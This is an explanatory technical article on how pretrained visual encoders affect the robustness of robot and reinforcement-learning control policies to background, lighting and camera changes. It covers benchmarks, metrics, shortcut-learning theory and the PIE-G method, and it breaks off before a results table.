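# Pretrained visual encoders and the robustness of control policies to visual distractors

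## What are pretrained encoders and visual distractors?

A pretrained visual encoder is a neural network that turns a camera image into a list of numbers, called features. It is trained on a large collection of photographs or video before it is used for control. Many robots and simulated agents now use such an encoder, with a second, usually much smaller network that maps the features to an action. Together, the two networks form a policy, a rule that maps camera images to movements.

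Policies trained in one scene often fail in another that differs only in appearance. For example, a robot that picked up a can nine times in ten may start to miss it after someone changes the wallpaper or moves a lamp. A distractor is anything visible that is irrelevant to choosing the right action, and a visual shift is a change in appearance that leaves the task and its physics the same. An encoder trained on millions of varied scenes might make a policy less sensitive to both, but it might also introduce spurious features, which correlate with the right answer in the encoder's training data without determining it. The evidence is mixed, partly because experiments differ in what they change in the scene and how they measure performance.

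### From image to action

Write $o$ for the camera image, $\phi$ for the encoder and $z = \phi(o)$ for the features. Most robots also read their own joint positions and velocities, a signal $p$ that roboticists call proprioception. The policy head $\pi$ is the trainable part that maps all this to an action:

$$a = \pi(\phi(o),\, p)$$

*R3M* (Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2022) uses a typical version of this design. The head is a two-layer network that takes $z$ and $p$, concatenated, as input. The encoder is frozen, meaning that its weights do not change while the policy is learned. The alternative is fine-tuning, where some or all of the encoder's weights keep changing during the control task.

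Nair and colleagues trained the head by behaviour cloning. A person or a script performs the task, a computer records images and actions, and the head learns to predict the recorded action by minimising $\lVert a_t - \pi(z_t, p_t)\rVert^2$ over every time step $t$. A few demonstrations can be enough, and some of their simulated tasks came with five. But the head is trained only on situations the demonstrator encountered, so a small error can take the robot into one that no recording covers.

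Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts the head so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Xiao, Radosavovic and colleagues (2022), in *Masked Visual Pre-training for Motor Control*, trained small heads this way on top of a frozen encoder in their system, MVP. They froze the encoder to keep it from overfitting to the scene at hand and to save memory and time, since the training signal doesn't have to travel back through the large network. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, formalized this arrangement by treating the frozen encoder as part of the environment. The head then takes $\phi(o)$ as the state of the world and cannot recover any detail that $\phi$ discards.

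The division is less clear in a vision-language-action model, which is a network pretrained on images and text and then trained further to output robot actions. The model still has a visual encoder, but the further training may have changed it a good deal.

### What it means to be robust

Suppose that an image depends on two things: the task state $s$ (where the can is, where the gripper is) and a nuisance $n$ (the wallpaper, the lamp, the unrelated mug). Then $o = g(s, n)$, where $g$ stands for the whole business of light, surfaces and lens. A policy is robust to the nuisance if it acts the same when only $n$ changes:

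$$\pi(\phi(g(s,n)),\,p) = \pi(\phi(g(s,n')),\,p) \quad \text{for all } s, n, n'$$

The equation holds if the encoder produces the same features for both images, or if the head gives no weight to the features that differ. A policy can therefore be robust even if its encoder captures the wallpaper, as long as the head does not learn to use that information. Exact equality is not necessary in practice, because an arm can take a slightly different path and still grasp the can. Experiments therefore count completed tasks.

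In *THE COLOSSEUM*, Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues (2024) stated a closely related condition. The distribution of inputs changes between training and test, $p(x_{test}) \neq p(x_{train})$, but the distribution of right actions given an input does not, $p(y_{test}|x_{test}) = p(y_{train}|x_{train})$. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The condition does not guarantee that the learned policy will act correctly at test time, because the policy learned to approximate the right action only on its training inputs.

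What counts as a nuisance depends on the task. Xiao and colleagues trained a robot to pick up a blue cube and then, at test time, put a green cube beside it. The colour of the wall is irrelevant in this task, but only colour distinguishes the target cube from the decoy, so an encoder that discarded colour would fail. Moving the camera also fits the definition of a nuisance, because it changes $n$ but not the correct action. However, a policy can ignore new wallpaper, whereas it has to compensate for a new camera angle because the same object appears in a different part of the image. These are different skills, and a single property of an encoder is unlikely to supply both.

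### How the encoders learn

The oldest way to pretrain a visual encoder is supervised classification. The network learns to name the main object in each photograph in ImageNet, and engineers then remove the final classification layer and keep the features beneath it. ImageNet's standard training set has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) objected that such labels reduce a rich image to a single concept from a fixed list.

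Contrastive learning does without labels. In MoCo, which He, Fan and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, the computer makes two views of one photograph by random cropping, recolouring and flipping, and the features $q$ of one view must match the features $k_+$ of the other better than they match those of many other photographs:

$$\mathcal{L}_q = -\log \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_+/\tau)}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i/\tau)}$$

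The sum runs over the matching view and all the others, and the constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates them. Several later objectives reuse this formula with other kinds of pairs.

DINO, the method of Caron and colleagues, keeps the two views but drops the comparison with other photographs. It uses self-distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the output of a teacher network that received a different crop. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. Caron and colleagues applied DINO to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compute a feature vector for each patch (the patch tokens) and one for the whole image (the summary token, often written CLS). When they plotted which parts of the image the summary token drew information from, the maps traced the outlines of objects, though they had not trained the network on outlines.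 DINO matches only summary tokens. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, added a second objective, in which the student must also match the teacher's patch tokens where the student's input is blanked out. They trained on 142 million curated images and intended the features to be used without fine-tuning.

Masked autoencoding, or MAE, hides a large share of an image's patches, typically 75%, and trains the network to reconstruct the missing pixels. Xiao and colleagues first trained MVP, an MAE encoder, on about 700,000 images, mostly of people handling objects. In *Where are we in the search for an Artificial Visual Cortex*, Majumdar, Yadav and colleagues trained a larger MAE encoder, VC-1, on about 5.6 million images from ImageNet and more than 4,000 hours of first-person video. Oquab and colleagues note that MAE features need fine-tuning to do well on ordinary vision tasks, so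 it is a little surprising that MVP works with its weights frozen.

Image-text encoders learn from captions. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web, using a contrastive loss of the form above, which trains it to match each image to its own caption among all those in the batch, and each caption to its own image. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduced SigLIP, which instead classifies each possible pair separately as matching or not. This mainly reduces the compute needed and improves performance at smaller batch sizes.

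The last family uses the order of frames in video. R3M was trained on Ego4D, more than 3,500 hours of video of people doing daily tasks. Its loss pulls frames that are close in time together in feature space, rewards features from which a second network can tell whether a clip matches its written description, and penalises large feature values to keep the representation sparse. Nair and colleagues hoped that this sparsity would exclude irrelevant information, such as backgrounds. VIP, by Ma and colleagues, treats each clip as an attempt to reach its final frame. It learns features in which the distance to that frame reflects the discounted number of steps remaining, an estimate of value in the reinforcement learning sense. It does not need a record of the actions people took in the video.

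### The test suites

Experimenters change the background, the lighting, the texture of the table, the colour or texture of the objects, the number of unrelated objects, or the camera position, or they add blur and noise to the image. Six test suites package such changes so that others can repeat the tests.

*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (2020) introduced the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, which uses simulated bodies that learn to walk, balance or reach. Agents train in one fixed scene and are then tested with random colours or with natural videos in place of the background. *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced the benchmark's successor, DMC-GB2. *RL-ViGen* (2023) covers a wider range of tasks and shifts, and no method tested on it handled all of them. In imitation learning, Xing, Gupta and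 colleagues found in *KitchenShift* that policies lacked robustness even to minor changes in a simulated kitchen. Xie, Lee and colleagues built Factor World in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (2023), and Pumacay and colleagues built The Colosseum. Fei, Wang and colleagues studied vision-language-action models in *LIBERO-Plus* (2025).

| Suite | How the policies learn | What changes at test |
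|---|---|---|
| DMControl Generalization Benchmark | Reinforcement learning | Colours of background, floor and body; video backgrounds |
| RL-ViGen | Reinforcement learning | Several kinds of shift across varied tasks |
| KitchenShift | Imitation | 7 factors, 3 tasks |
| Factor World | Behaviour cloning | 11 factors, 19 tasks |
| The Colosseum | Mostly behaviour cloning | 14 factors, 20 tasks |
| LIBERO-Plus | Mostly imitation, in vision-language-action models | 7 factors, including camera, light, background and noise |

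Some of these factors are not visual shifts. The Colosseum varies friction and mass, which alters the physics, and LIBERO-Plus rewrites the instructions and changes the robot's starting pose. An average over every factor in a suite is therefore a poor measure of robustness to distractors, and the separate scores for background, light and added objects are more useful. The Colosseum also has support from real-world tests. Pumacay and colleagues rebuilt four of its tasks with a real arm and 3D-printed objects, and success under the simulated changes correlated with success under the real ones ($R^2 = 0.614$).

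Even when a test varies only one factor, the score can be a misleading measure of the encoder. Several models in LIBERO-Plus lost only about ten points under new lighting. Fei and colleagues then blacked out the main camera but left the one on the robot's wrist, and three models still succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time. They concluded that much of the resistance to lighting changes came from the close-up wrist view, which the lighting affects less. Models without a wrist camera did far worse. OpenVLA, for instance, fell from 76.5% to 4.4%.

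Scores on this suite have also changed quickly. The ten models of 2025 ranged from 14.5% to 92.5% under new backgrounds. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 94.1% under new backgrounds and 87.8% over all seven factors. It also reports that the vision-language-action model π0.5 scored about two points lower overall but slightly higher on backgrounds. Newer suites, such as *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), are already appearing.

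### Three ways to keep score

The simplest measure of robustness is the success rate under the shift. The second is the absolute drop, which is the success rate in the training scene minus the success rate under the shift. Xie and colleagues call this the generalization gap. The third is retention, which is the success rate under the shift divided by the success rate in the training scene. The Colosseum ranks its entrants by percentage change, which is retention minus one.

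The choice of metric can reverse a ranking. In a hypothetical example, two policies differ only in their encoder. With a new background, policy A's success rate falls from 90% to 60%, and policy B's falls from 40% to 20%. A does better on success under shift (60% against 20%) and retention (67% against 50%), but B does better on absolute drop because it lost 20 points and A lost 30. B's smaller drop doesn't show that its encoder is better, since a policy that starts at 40% has fewer points to lose.

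Retention can also be higher for the policy that succeeds less often under shift. Under the lighting changes of LIBERO-Plus, the success rate of the model π0 fell from 94.2% to 79.6%, and that of the related model π0-fast fell from 85.5% to 73.0%. π0 has the higher success under shift, but π0-fast has the smaller drop (12.5 points against 14.6) and slightly higher retention (85.4% against 84.5%). With $u$ for success under shift and $d$ for the drop, retention equals $u/(u+d)$, so an encoder with both higher success under shift and a smaller drop always has higher retention.

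Someone deploying a robot should care about success under the shift. Retention comes closer to measuring what an encoder adds to robustness, as distinct from general competence, but it is erratic when training success is low and undefined when training success is zero. Pumacay and colleagues found several such cases. Unfamiliarity also doesn't explain every lost point. When they applied all the perturbations at once, PerAct, a policy that works from a 3D reconstruction of the scene, scored 6.4%, which was 28.1 points below its unperturbed result. Training on perturbed scenes recovered only 21.1 of those points, so some of the perturbed scenes were probably just harder.

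### Which changes hurt most

Xie and colleagues measured the factors one at a time on a real mobile robot. The policy had learned from more than 115,000 human demonstrations, and its task was to pick up a named object, such as a drinks can or a bag of crisps, from a cabinet top. The success rates in the table are theirs, and the other two columns are calculated from those rates.

| Test condition | Success | Absolute drop (points) | Retention |
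|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 91.7% | – | – |
| New background | 88.9% | 2.8 | 97% |
| New lighting | 83.3% | 8.4 | 91% |
| New distractor objects | 80.6% | 11.1 | 88% |
| New table texture | 52.8% | 38.9 | 58% |
| New camera angle | 45.8% | 45.9 | 50% |

With only two trials per object in each new condition, the order of the middle rows could easily change on a rerun, but the gap between them and the last two rows is much too wide to reverse. The comparison of background and table is especially clean because Xie and colleagues covered both with the same patterned paper. The paper barely reduced successes when it was on the wall behind the workspace, but reduced them by more than a third when it was on the surface under the objects.

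The table's ranking of factors partly reflects the training data, not just how hard each factor is in itself. The demonstrations contained many different backgrounds but only three tables and one head-camera angle. In Factor World, where Xie and colleagues controlled the variety in the training data, backgrounds were harder than lighting or distractor objects. Camera position and table texture were still among the hard factors, and new object textures were about as hard as a new camera position. Raising the number of training environments from 5 to 100 cut the largest gap from 0.4 to below 0.1.

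Other suites agree about the camera, at least for policies that work directly from 2D images, but disagree about much of the rest. In The Colosseum, distractor objects, lighting and the colour of the target did the most damage. The suites may disagree partly because the sizes of their visual shifts differ, and there is no common unit for measuring them. For example, one laboratory may add a coloured spotlight while another dims a lamp. Results for combined changes also vary. For 16 of the 21 pairs of factors in Factor World, making both changes gave a result within 6% of the harder one alone, whereas applying all the changes at once in The Colosseum cut success by at least 75%.

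Xie and colleagues also tested remedies. Randomly cropping the training images helped with new camera angles and, more surprisingly, with new table textures. Adding demonstrations from other robot tasks, such as opening a fridge, made the picking policy more robust to all the shifts, although it barely changed the policy's score in the training scene. Pretrained encoders helped less. In Factor World, policies built on R3M and CLIP performed well in the training environments but much worse under many of the shifts, though CLIP outperformed a network trained from scratch when the objects had new textures.

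## How could an encoder reduce or increase reliance on the background?

A drop in success under a visual shift, like that of the R3M and CLIP policies in Factor World, does not show what went wrong. A policy with a pretrained encoder can fail in three ways when the scene changes, and a different encoder would fix only some of them.

The encoder may discard information the task needs. It then produces the same features for two task states $s$ and $s'$ that call for different actions, $\phi(g(s,n)) = \phi(g(s',n))$, and no head can act correctly in both. For example, an encoder that ignores colour could not distinguish the blue cube from its green decoy. This information loss usually lowers success in the training scene as well, so retention can be high even when the policy is poor.

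An encoder can keep nuisance information, such as the background, along with everything the task needs, and the policy head can then rely on the nuisance. This shortcut use arises when the nuisance was correlated with the correct action in the training data, and the training score does not reveal it.

The remaining case is feature drift, where new wallpaper moves the features into a region outside the head's training data and the head's output becomes more or less arbitrary. For a linear head, the error from either drift or shortcut use is the displacement of the features multiplied by the head's weights. A nonlinear head can be insensitive to small changes in a feature and still produce large errors after a large change.

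An experimenter can partly tell these failures apart by freezing the encoder and retraining only the head on demonstrations with many backgrounds. If the success rate under new backgrounds recovers, the features already held enough information. If it doesn't, the information is either missing or encoded in a way that a small head can't extract.

### A worked illustration

As an illustration, suppose a robot has to reach for an object at horizontal position $u$, and the right action is $2u$. A lamp casts the object's shadow on the back wall at position $v$. The lamp never moves during training, so $v = u$ in every training image. The encoder outputs two features, $u$ and $e \cdot v$, where $e$ is how strongly it expresses the background. Pretraining has fixed $e$, and the head cannot change it.

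A linear head computes $a = w_1 u + w_2 (e v)$. Since $v = u$ in training, any pair of weights with $w_1 + e w_2 = 2$ fits every training image perfectly. Gradient descent that starts from zero picks one of them. Each update is a multiple of the feature vector, which in training always points along $(1, e)$, so the weights travel along that line until they reach a solution:

$$(w_1, w_2) = \frac{2}{1+e^2}\,(1, e)$$

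This is the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. The action depends on the background with an effective weight of $e w_2 = 2e^2/(1+e^2)$. The strength $e$ is squared in the numerator because a larger feature gets a larger weight, and the head multiplies the feature by that weight.

Now someone moves the lamp. The object is at $u = 0.5$, so the correct action is 1, but the shadow falls at $v = -0.5$.

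| Background strength $e$ | Weight on object | Weight on background | Action after the lamp moves (right: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1.80 | −0.80 |

All three policies perform perfectly in training. After the shift, one is barely affected, one stops responding to the object, and one reaches in the wrong direction. The demonstrations, the head and the learning rule are identical, so the difference comes entirely from the encoder. Pretraining can therefore suppress a shortcut or amplify it. The benefit of suppression is easily lost, since a layer that rescales every feature to unit variance before the head would set $e$ back to 1.

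Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) studied a similar case in control in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, using a task with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. Each observation combined 100 numbers that encode the state the same way on every level with 1,000 that encode it differently on each level. With a single training level, a policy can be optimal with any division of weight between the two blocks, but only a policy that ignores the level-specific block carries over to new levels. They proved that in a one-step version of the task, gradient descent cannot remove the level-specific part of the policy. In their experiments, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs.

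Song and colleagues also found a less artificial case in the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*. The timer on the scoreboard goes up as the character advances, and an agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the full training reward. When they blacked out the scoreboard during training, the average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40.

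### A background that never varies

Many robots learn in front of one laboratory wall, which correlates with nothing because it never changes. It can still do harm. Continuing the illustration, let the background feature have the constant value $c$ in training, and let the right action be $2u + b$, where $b$ is a fixed offset (the arm must always reach a little lower, say). The head also has an ordinary constant term $w_0$. It needs $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 e c + w_0 = b$, and the minimum-norm solution divides the offset between the constant term and the wall. When the wall's value changes from $c$ to $c'$, every action moves by

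$$\Delta a = b\,\frac{e^2 c\,(c' - c)}{1 + e^2c^2}$$

With $b = c = 1$ and $c' = -1$, the shift is −0.02 for $e = 0.1$, −1 for $e = 1$ and −1.8 for $e = 3$. The robot still tracks the object correctly, but it misses by the same distance every time.

A policy can depend on a background that predicted nothing in its training data, because in practice its head starts from random weights. Training corrects only the sum of the constant terms, so some arbitrary dependence on the wall remains. If the weights started at zero and no offset were needed, the wall would get no weight.

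### When the training data break the tie

Both calculations assume that the background's effect can't be separated from everything else in the training images. If the shadow and the object don't always vary together, plain least squares gives the object a weight of 2 and the background a weight of 0, whatever the value of $e$. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, proved more generally that a linear model's expected reliance on the spurious feature is zero when the data determine the fit and there is no regularisation, even if that feature correlates strongly with the real one.

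Regularisation brings the reliance back. Suppose that $u$ and $v$ each have unit variance and a correlation of $r$, and that training adds a penalty of $\lambda(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, often called weight decay. The effective weight on the background is then

$$\frac{2r\lambda}{(1+\lambda)(1+\lambda/e^2) - r^2}$$

For $r = 0.95$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, it is 0.02 at $e = 0.1$, 0.62 at $e = 1$ and 0.91 at $e = 3$. It rises with $e$ because the penalty discourages large weights, and a strongly expressed background needs only a small weight to affect the output. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the value at $e = 3$ falls to about 0.02, so a little variety in the training scenes can offset a lot of amplification if the penalty is weak.

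Bombari and Mondelli proved that the penalty $\lambda$ with the lowest test loss on data like the training data lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature is positive and still rises with $\lambda$. An engineer who tunes $\lambda$ on held-out data from the training scene will therefore tend to choose a policy that depends somewhat on the background, because the background is helpful in that scene.

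### Predictivity and availability

The strength $e$ is a simple case of what Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call availability, meaning how easily a model can extract a feature from its input. They distinguish it from predictivity, the probability that the feature alone indicates the right label. They varied the two separately in synthetic data. To vary availability, they multiplied a feature by a constant, as $e$ does, or passed it through random nonlinear layers. They measured shortcut bias, which is the model's reliance on the more available feature minus a statistically optimal classifier's reliance on that feature.

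When two features both had a predictivity of 0.9, nonlinear networks relied more on the one with the larger scale. If a less predictive feature was amplified enough, they relied more on it than on the more predictive one. This bias was stronger in deeper networks.

Networks also tend to rely more on features that take up more of the image. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label, and a standard image network (ResNet-18) relied more on the larger shape even when the smaller one predicted the label better. In photographs of birds in front of land or water, they raised accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background by enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or desaturating the background. The effect also appeared in networks pretrained on ImageNet. It matters for robots because the background often fills most of the frame.

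Hermann and colleagues found that linear models had almost no shortcut bias, and that a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to create it. This seems to conflict with the worked illustration, which has a linear head. But the two features in their experiments varied separately within each class, so the data could determine a linear model's weights, which the data in the illustration cannot do. Their proof also assumes that examples of a class lie very close together.

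Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dropped that last assumption. They modelled the training data as clusters, a few large ones that contain the shortcut and some small ones that contradict it. If the cluster centres $\mu_k$ are at right angles, the trained linear network gives the direction of cluster $k$ a weight of magnitude

$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\bar\sigma^2 + \pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}$$

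where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data and $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average variance within clusters. Take centres of length 1, a cluster with 47.5% of the data and another with 2.5%. At a variance of 0.001 their weights are 1.00 and 0.96, so the rare cases count almost as much as the common ones. At a variance of 0.5 the weights are 0.49 and 0.05. Real images vary a great deal within any such cluster, so linear heads are probably not safe from shortcuts either. Lim and colleagues also found that the directions a network learns fastest tend to be the shortcut ones, and in the bird photographs these directions focused on the background.

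For a network trained from scratch, a feature's availability, or how easily the network can extract it, depends on the images and the architecture. With a frozen encoder, the policy head learns from the encoder's features, and pretraining has already set their availability. A shortcut that is hard to extract from pixels may be easy to read from these features, or the reverse. Fine-tuning complicates this because the availability of the encoder's features can change as the policy learns the task.

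Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, applied this account to robot policies, treating the object's shape and pose as the real cue and a background texture as the shortcut. They started with 200 recorded episodes on a two-armed robot and used a generative video model to change the backgrounds and lighting. They report a gain of over 54% in success outside the training conditions, though robustness rose and fell as the share of synthetic video increased. The result supports the idea that breaking the correlation in the data helps, but it does not test availability, because they changed the data and not how strongly the encoder expresses the background.

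### Can video alone reveal the task state?

An ideal encoder would keep only the task state. In *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024) examine whether pretraining can find such an encoder from video without recorded actions. The answer depends on whether the noise in the images is correlated over time.

Their basic model has a finite set of hidden states. Actions move the world from one state to another, and each state produces images with some random variation. No two states can produce the same image, so an encoder could in principle identify the state from any image. In the simpler setting, the variation is independent in each frame, like sensor noise. The harder setting adds exogenous noise, which has its own dynamics and does not respond to the agent's actions. Examples include people walking past, cars,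 leaves and slowly changing light. A wall that stays the same within each video but differs between videos also fits the definition.

Misra and colleagues analysed two ways to learn from such videos. Forward modelling predicts a later frame from the features of the current one. Temporal contrastive learning trains a classifier to tell whether a second frame really came from later in the same video or from a different one. In both cases they then freeze the encoder and run reinforcement learning on its output. Their guarantee rests on three main assumptions:

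- The videos cover every reachable state with probability at least $\eta_{min}$, and the people in them act on the state and not on the noise.
- The networks are expressive enough to represent the best possible predictor.
- Any two states lead to distinguishably different futures. For forward modelling, the margin $\beta_{for}$ must be above zero:

$$\beta_{for} = \inf_{s_1 \neq s_2} \mathbb{E}_k \lVert P(X' \mid s_1, k) - P(X' \mid s_2, k)\rVert_{TV}$$

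Here $X'$ is the frame $k$ steps later, and the double bars measure how far apart the two distributions are.

Without exogenous noise, these assumptions suffice. Given $n$ videos of $H$ steps in a world with $S$ states, forward modelling assigns an image to its true state, up to a relabelling, with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{4S^3H^2}{\eta_{min}^2\,\beta_{for}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{|\mathcal{F}|\,|\Phi|}{\delta}}$$

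Here $|\mathcal{F}|$ and $|\Phi|$ are the numbers of candidate predictors and encoders, and the bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. The error shrinks as the number of videos grows. Contrastive learning has the same guarantee with a smaller or equal margin. The guarantee holds because, if the noise is independent from frame to frame, only the state in the current frame helps predict a later one. The amount of practice the agent then needs does not grow with the size of the family of encoders, because the encoder has already been learned from video.

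This argument fails under exogenous noise, because the noise also helps predict the future. Misra and colleagues used a small construction to prove how severe the problem can be. The image shows $d$ binary switches. The agent controls one of them, and each of the others flips at random with probability $p$. In the videos, the person operating the controlled switch also flips it with probability $p$. The videos are therefore statistically identical whichever switch is the controlled one, so no amount of video can identify it. The encoder must either record all $2^d$ combinations of switches or risk discarding the state of the one the agent controls.

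So for any encoder with at most $2^{1/(4\varepsilon)-1}$ distinct outputs, there is a world of this kind where the final policy falls more than $\varepsilon$ short of the best one. This limit is 16 outputs for a shortfall of 0.05 and about 17 million for 0.01. More videos and more practice do not help, but recorded actions make the problem easy to learn because only one switch responds to the actions.

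This worst case concerns compact encoders with a discrete output. The encoders in robotics produce hundreds of continuous numbers, which often leaves room for both the state and the noise. They may then avoid losing information, but the head still has to learn which features matter, as in the worked illustration. Misra and colleagues also note that video may be enough when the agent's own state predicts the future better than anything else of similar size in the image.

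Their simulations used a grid world, where the agent must reach a key, and two scenarios from the first-person shooter ViZDoom. To add exogenous noise, they overlaid ten coloured diamonds that start at random positions and move along predictable paths. Without the diamonds, forward modelling and contrastive learning both produced encoders that supported successful policies. When the diamonds jumped to new random positions in every frame, forward modelling lost only a little performance in the grid world.

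With moving diamonds, the contrastive encoders failed completely. Images reconstructed from their features showed the diamonds but omitted important parts of the game. Forward modelling still supported learning, although much less well in the grid world, and it got worse as the diamonds became larger or more numerous. A comparison method called ACRO did best on every task. It learns features by predicting the recorded action from a pair of frames, and the diamonds' paths don't help with that prediction.

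Contrastive learning is more fragile than forward modelling because its classifier can use any cue that links two frames, and a predictable diamond works as well as the agent. In a small example where state and noise are equally predictable, Misra and colleagues proved that the contrastive loss is the same for an encoder that keeps the state and one that keeps only the noise, however little of the image the noise occupies. Forward modelling has to predict the whole frame, so it favours the state as long as noise occupies less than about half of the image.

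R3M and VIP also learn from the order of frames, in home videos full of exogenous motion. The theory gives a reason to expect them to encode that motion, but they may not, because the encoders in the simulations were small and learned from a single game, and R3M's language objective adds a signal about what the person is doing.

### Where the features go when the scene changes

Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) measured feature drift directly in *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, using a simple platform game they built for the purpose. They trained an agent with one fixed appearance, froze its encoder and recorded its 256 features. Then they changed the background, added moving shapes that resembled the agent, or altered the agent's look.

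They described the features by principal components, the directions along which the training features vary most, in descending order. If a visual shift moved the features evenly in all 256 directions, the first ten would account for about 4% of the squared movement of the average. They accounted for far more:

| Change in appearance | Share of the mean shift in the first ten components |
|---|---|
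| Background | 87.5% |
| Agent-like distractors | 96.1% |
| Agent's appearance | 85.2% |

So the new scenes mostly moved the features along familiar directions, to values that were rare in training, and the head had to extrapolate. Most of the overall change was a shift in the average, much like the one caused by the new wall in the illustration. The familiar directions also carry information about the task, so deleting them would remove that information too. In the maze game Heist, for example, a moderate shift along the first component changed the agent's choices much more than in the four other games tested.

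The table's figures may be too high because the training features came from many game states and the test features from a single fixed state. Part of the measured displacement could therefore reflect the game state rather than the new appearance. But the pattern also appeared on two simulated control tasks with real video backgrounds, where the first ten components held 94–98% of the mean shift.

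The encoder in these tests was a small convolutional network trained on the task itself, so the figures may not apply to pretrained encoders. Zelezetsky and colleagues repeated the analysis with a frozen DINOv2. Under mild changes the results were similar, with 94–98% of the change in variance in the first ten components. Under the strongest video backgrounds, an increasing share of the change fell outside those components, and this effect was larger than for the task-trained network. A general-purpose encoder represents many things that never appear in the training scene, so a busy new background can activate features that hardly varied during the head's training.

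They also tried adding random noise to the features during training, without changing the encoder. The noise was added along the leading components and scaled to each component's normal variation. This raised the return under new appearances by up to 20% in their own game, and from roughly 13 to 20 on a simulated door-opening task. Unscaled noise in every direction made the agent perform worse. The advantage shrank when they inverted the image's colours or combined several changes at once, which are the cases where the features changed in unfamiliar directions.

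## Do frozen encoders help reinforcement learning when the scene changes?

An agent that learns by trial and error collects its own images, so if it trains in only one scene, they all show the same background. Zelezetsky and colleagues tried to compensate by adding noise to the features. An older approach takes the features from a network that was trained elsewhere and then frozen.

In *Mid-Level Visual Representations Improve Generalization and Sample Efficiency*, Sax, Emi and colleagues (2018) trained simulated navigation agents on features from networks that had learned standard vision problems, such as estimating distance or finding edges. These agents worked in new buildings where agents trained from raw pixels failed. Chen, Sax and colleagues (2020) extended the approach to robot arms in *Robust Policies via Mid-Level Visual Representations*. They found that it handled large visual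 shifts better than domain randomization, which randomly varies the look of the training scene.

Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, trained 240 encoders and more than 10,000 policies on a simulated robot. Many of the policies were robust to realistic shifts. An encoder's performance on a simple prediction task under a shift reliably indicated how well the policy using it would do. But the encoders had learned from images of the robot, so the study doesn't show whether encoders trained on unrelated photographs would work as well.

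### How PIE-G works

Yuan, Xue and colleagues used a frozen encoder in PIE-G, the system they describe in *Pre-Trained Image Encoder for Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The encoder is a ResNet-18, a convolutional network whose ImageNet weights are publicly available. PIE-G takes its features from the second of the network's four groups of layers. For an image of 84 × 84 pixels, these features form an 11 × 11 grid with 128 numbers at each position. The encoder processes three consecutive frames separately, and a trainable layer then compresses the combined features for the policy head.

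The head learns with DrQ-v2, a model-free algorithm, which means that it learns to act without learning to predict what the world will do next (as world-model agents do). An actor chooses actions, and a critic $Q(s,a)$ estimates the future reward that follows action $a$ in state $s$. The critic's target combines the rewards of the next $n$ steps with an estimate of everything after them:

$$y = R_n + \gamma^n \min\big(Q'_1(s', a'),\; Q'_2(s', a')\big)$$

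Here $R_n$ is the sum of those $n$ rewards, each discounted by one more factor of $\gamma$ than the one before. The state $n$ steps later is $s'$, the actor's action in that state is $a'$, and $Q'_1$ and $Q'_2$ are slowly updated copies of two critics. The smaller of their two estimates is used to guard against overestimating the value.

For the tests with new backgrounds, Yuan and colleagues also blended each training image $o$ with an unrelated picture $I$, giving $o' = \alpha o + (1-\alpha) I$, a step called random overlay. In outline, the critic then minimises

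$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q(s^{aug},a) - y\big)^2$$

where $s^{aug}$ is the blended observation. The clean and the blended image share one target, so the critic pays a price for relying on any feature that the unrelated picture disturbs. The idea comes from SVEA, an earlier method that trains a small encoder from scratch. SVEA is therefore the most informative rival.

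PIE-G also changes how the encoder uses batch normalization. This operation rescales each of the network's channels (one of the 128 numbers, taken over all positions) by the channel's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat{x} = g\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + b$$

Engineers who freeze a network usually freeze the batch-normalization statistics $\mu$ and $\sigma$ along with the weights. In PIE-G, Yuan and colleagues freeze only the weights, including the scale $g$ and shift $b$. They keep updating the statistics while the policy learns, and at test time they compute them from the images the agent sees.

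### Results with new backgrounds, colours and textures

Yuan and colleagues trained agents for 500,000 steps in the plain scenes of the DMControl Generalization Benchmark and tested them with video backgrounds. The easy setting replaces only the background. The hard setting uses busier, fast-switching videos and also removes the ground. The table gives the average return, or total reward per episode, which can reach 1,000. TLDA, another from-scratch method, adapts its augmentation to the task.

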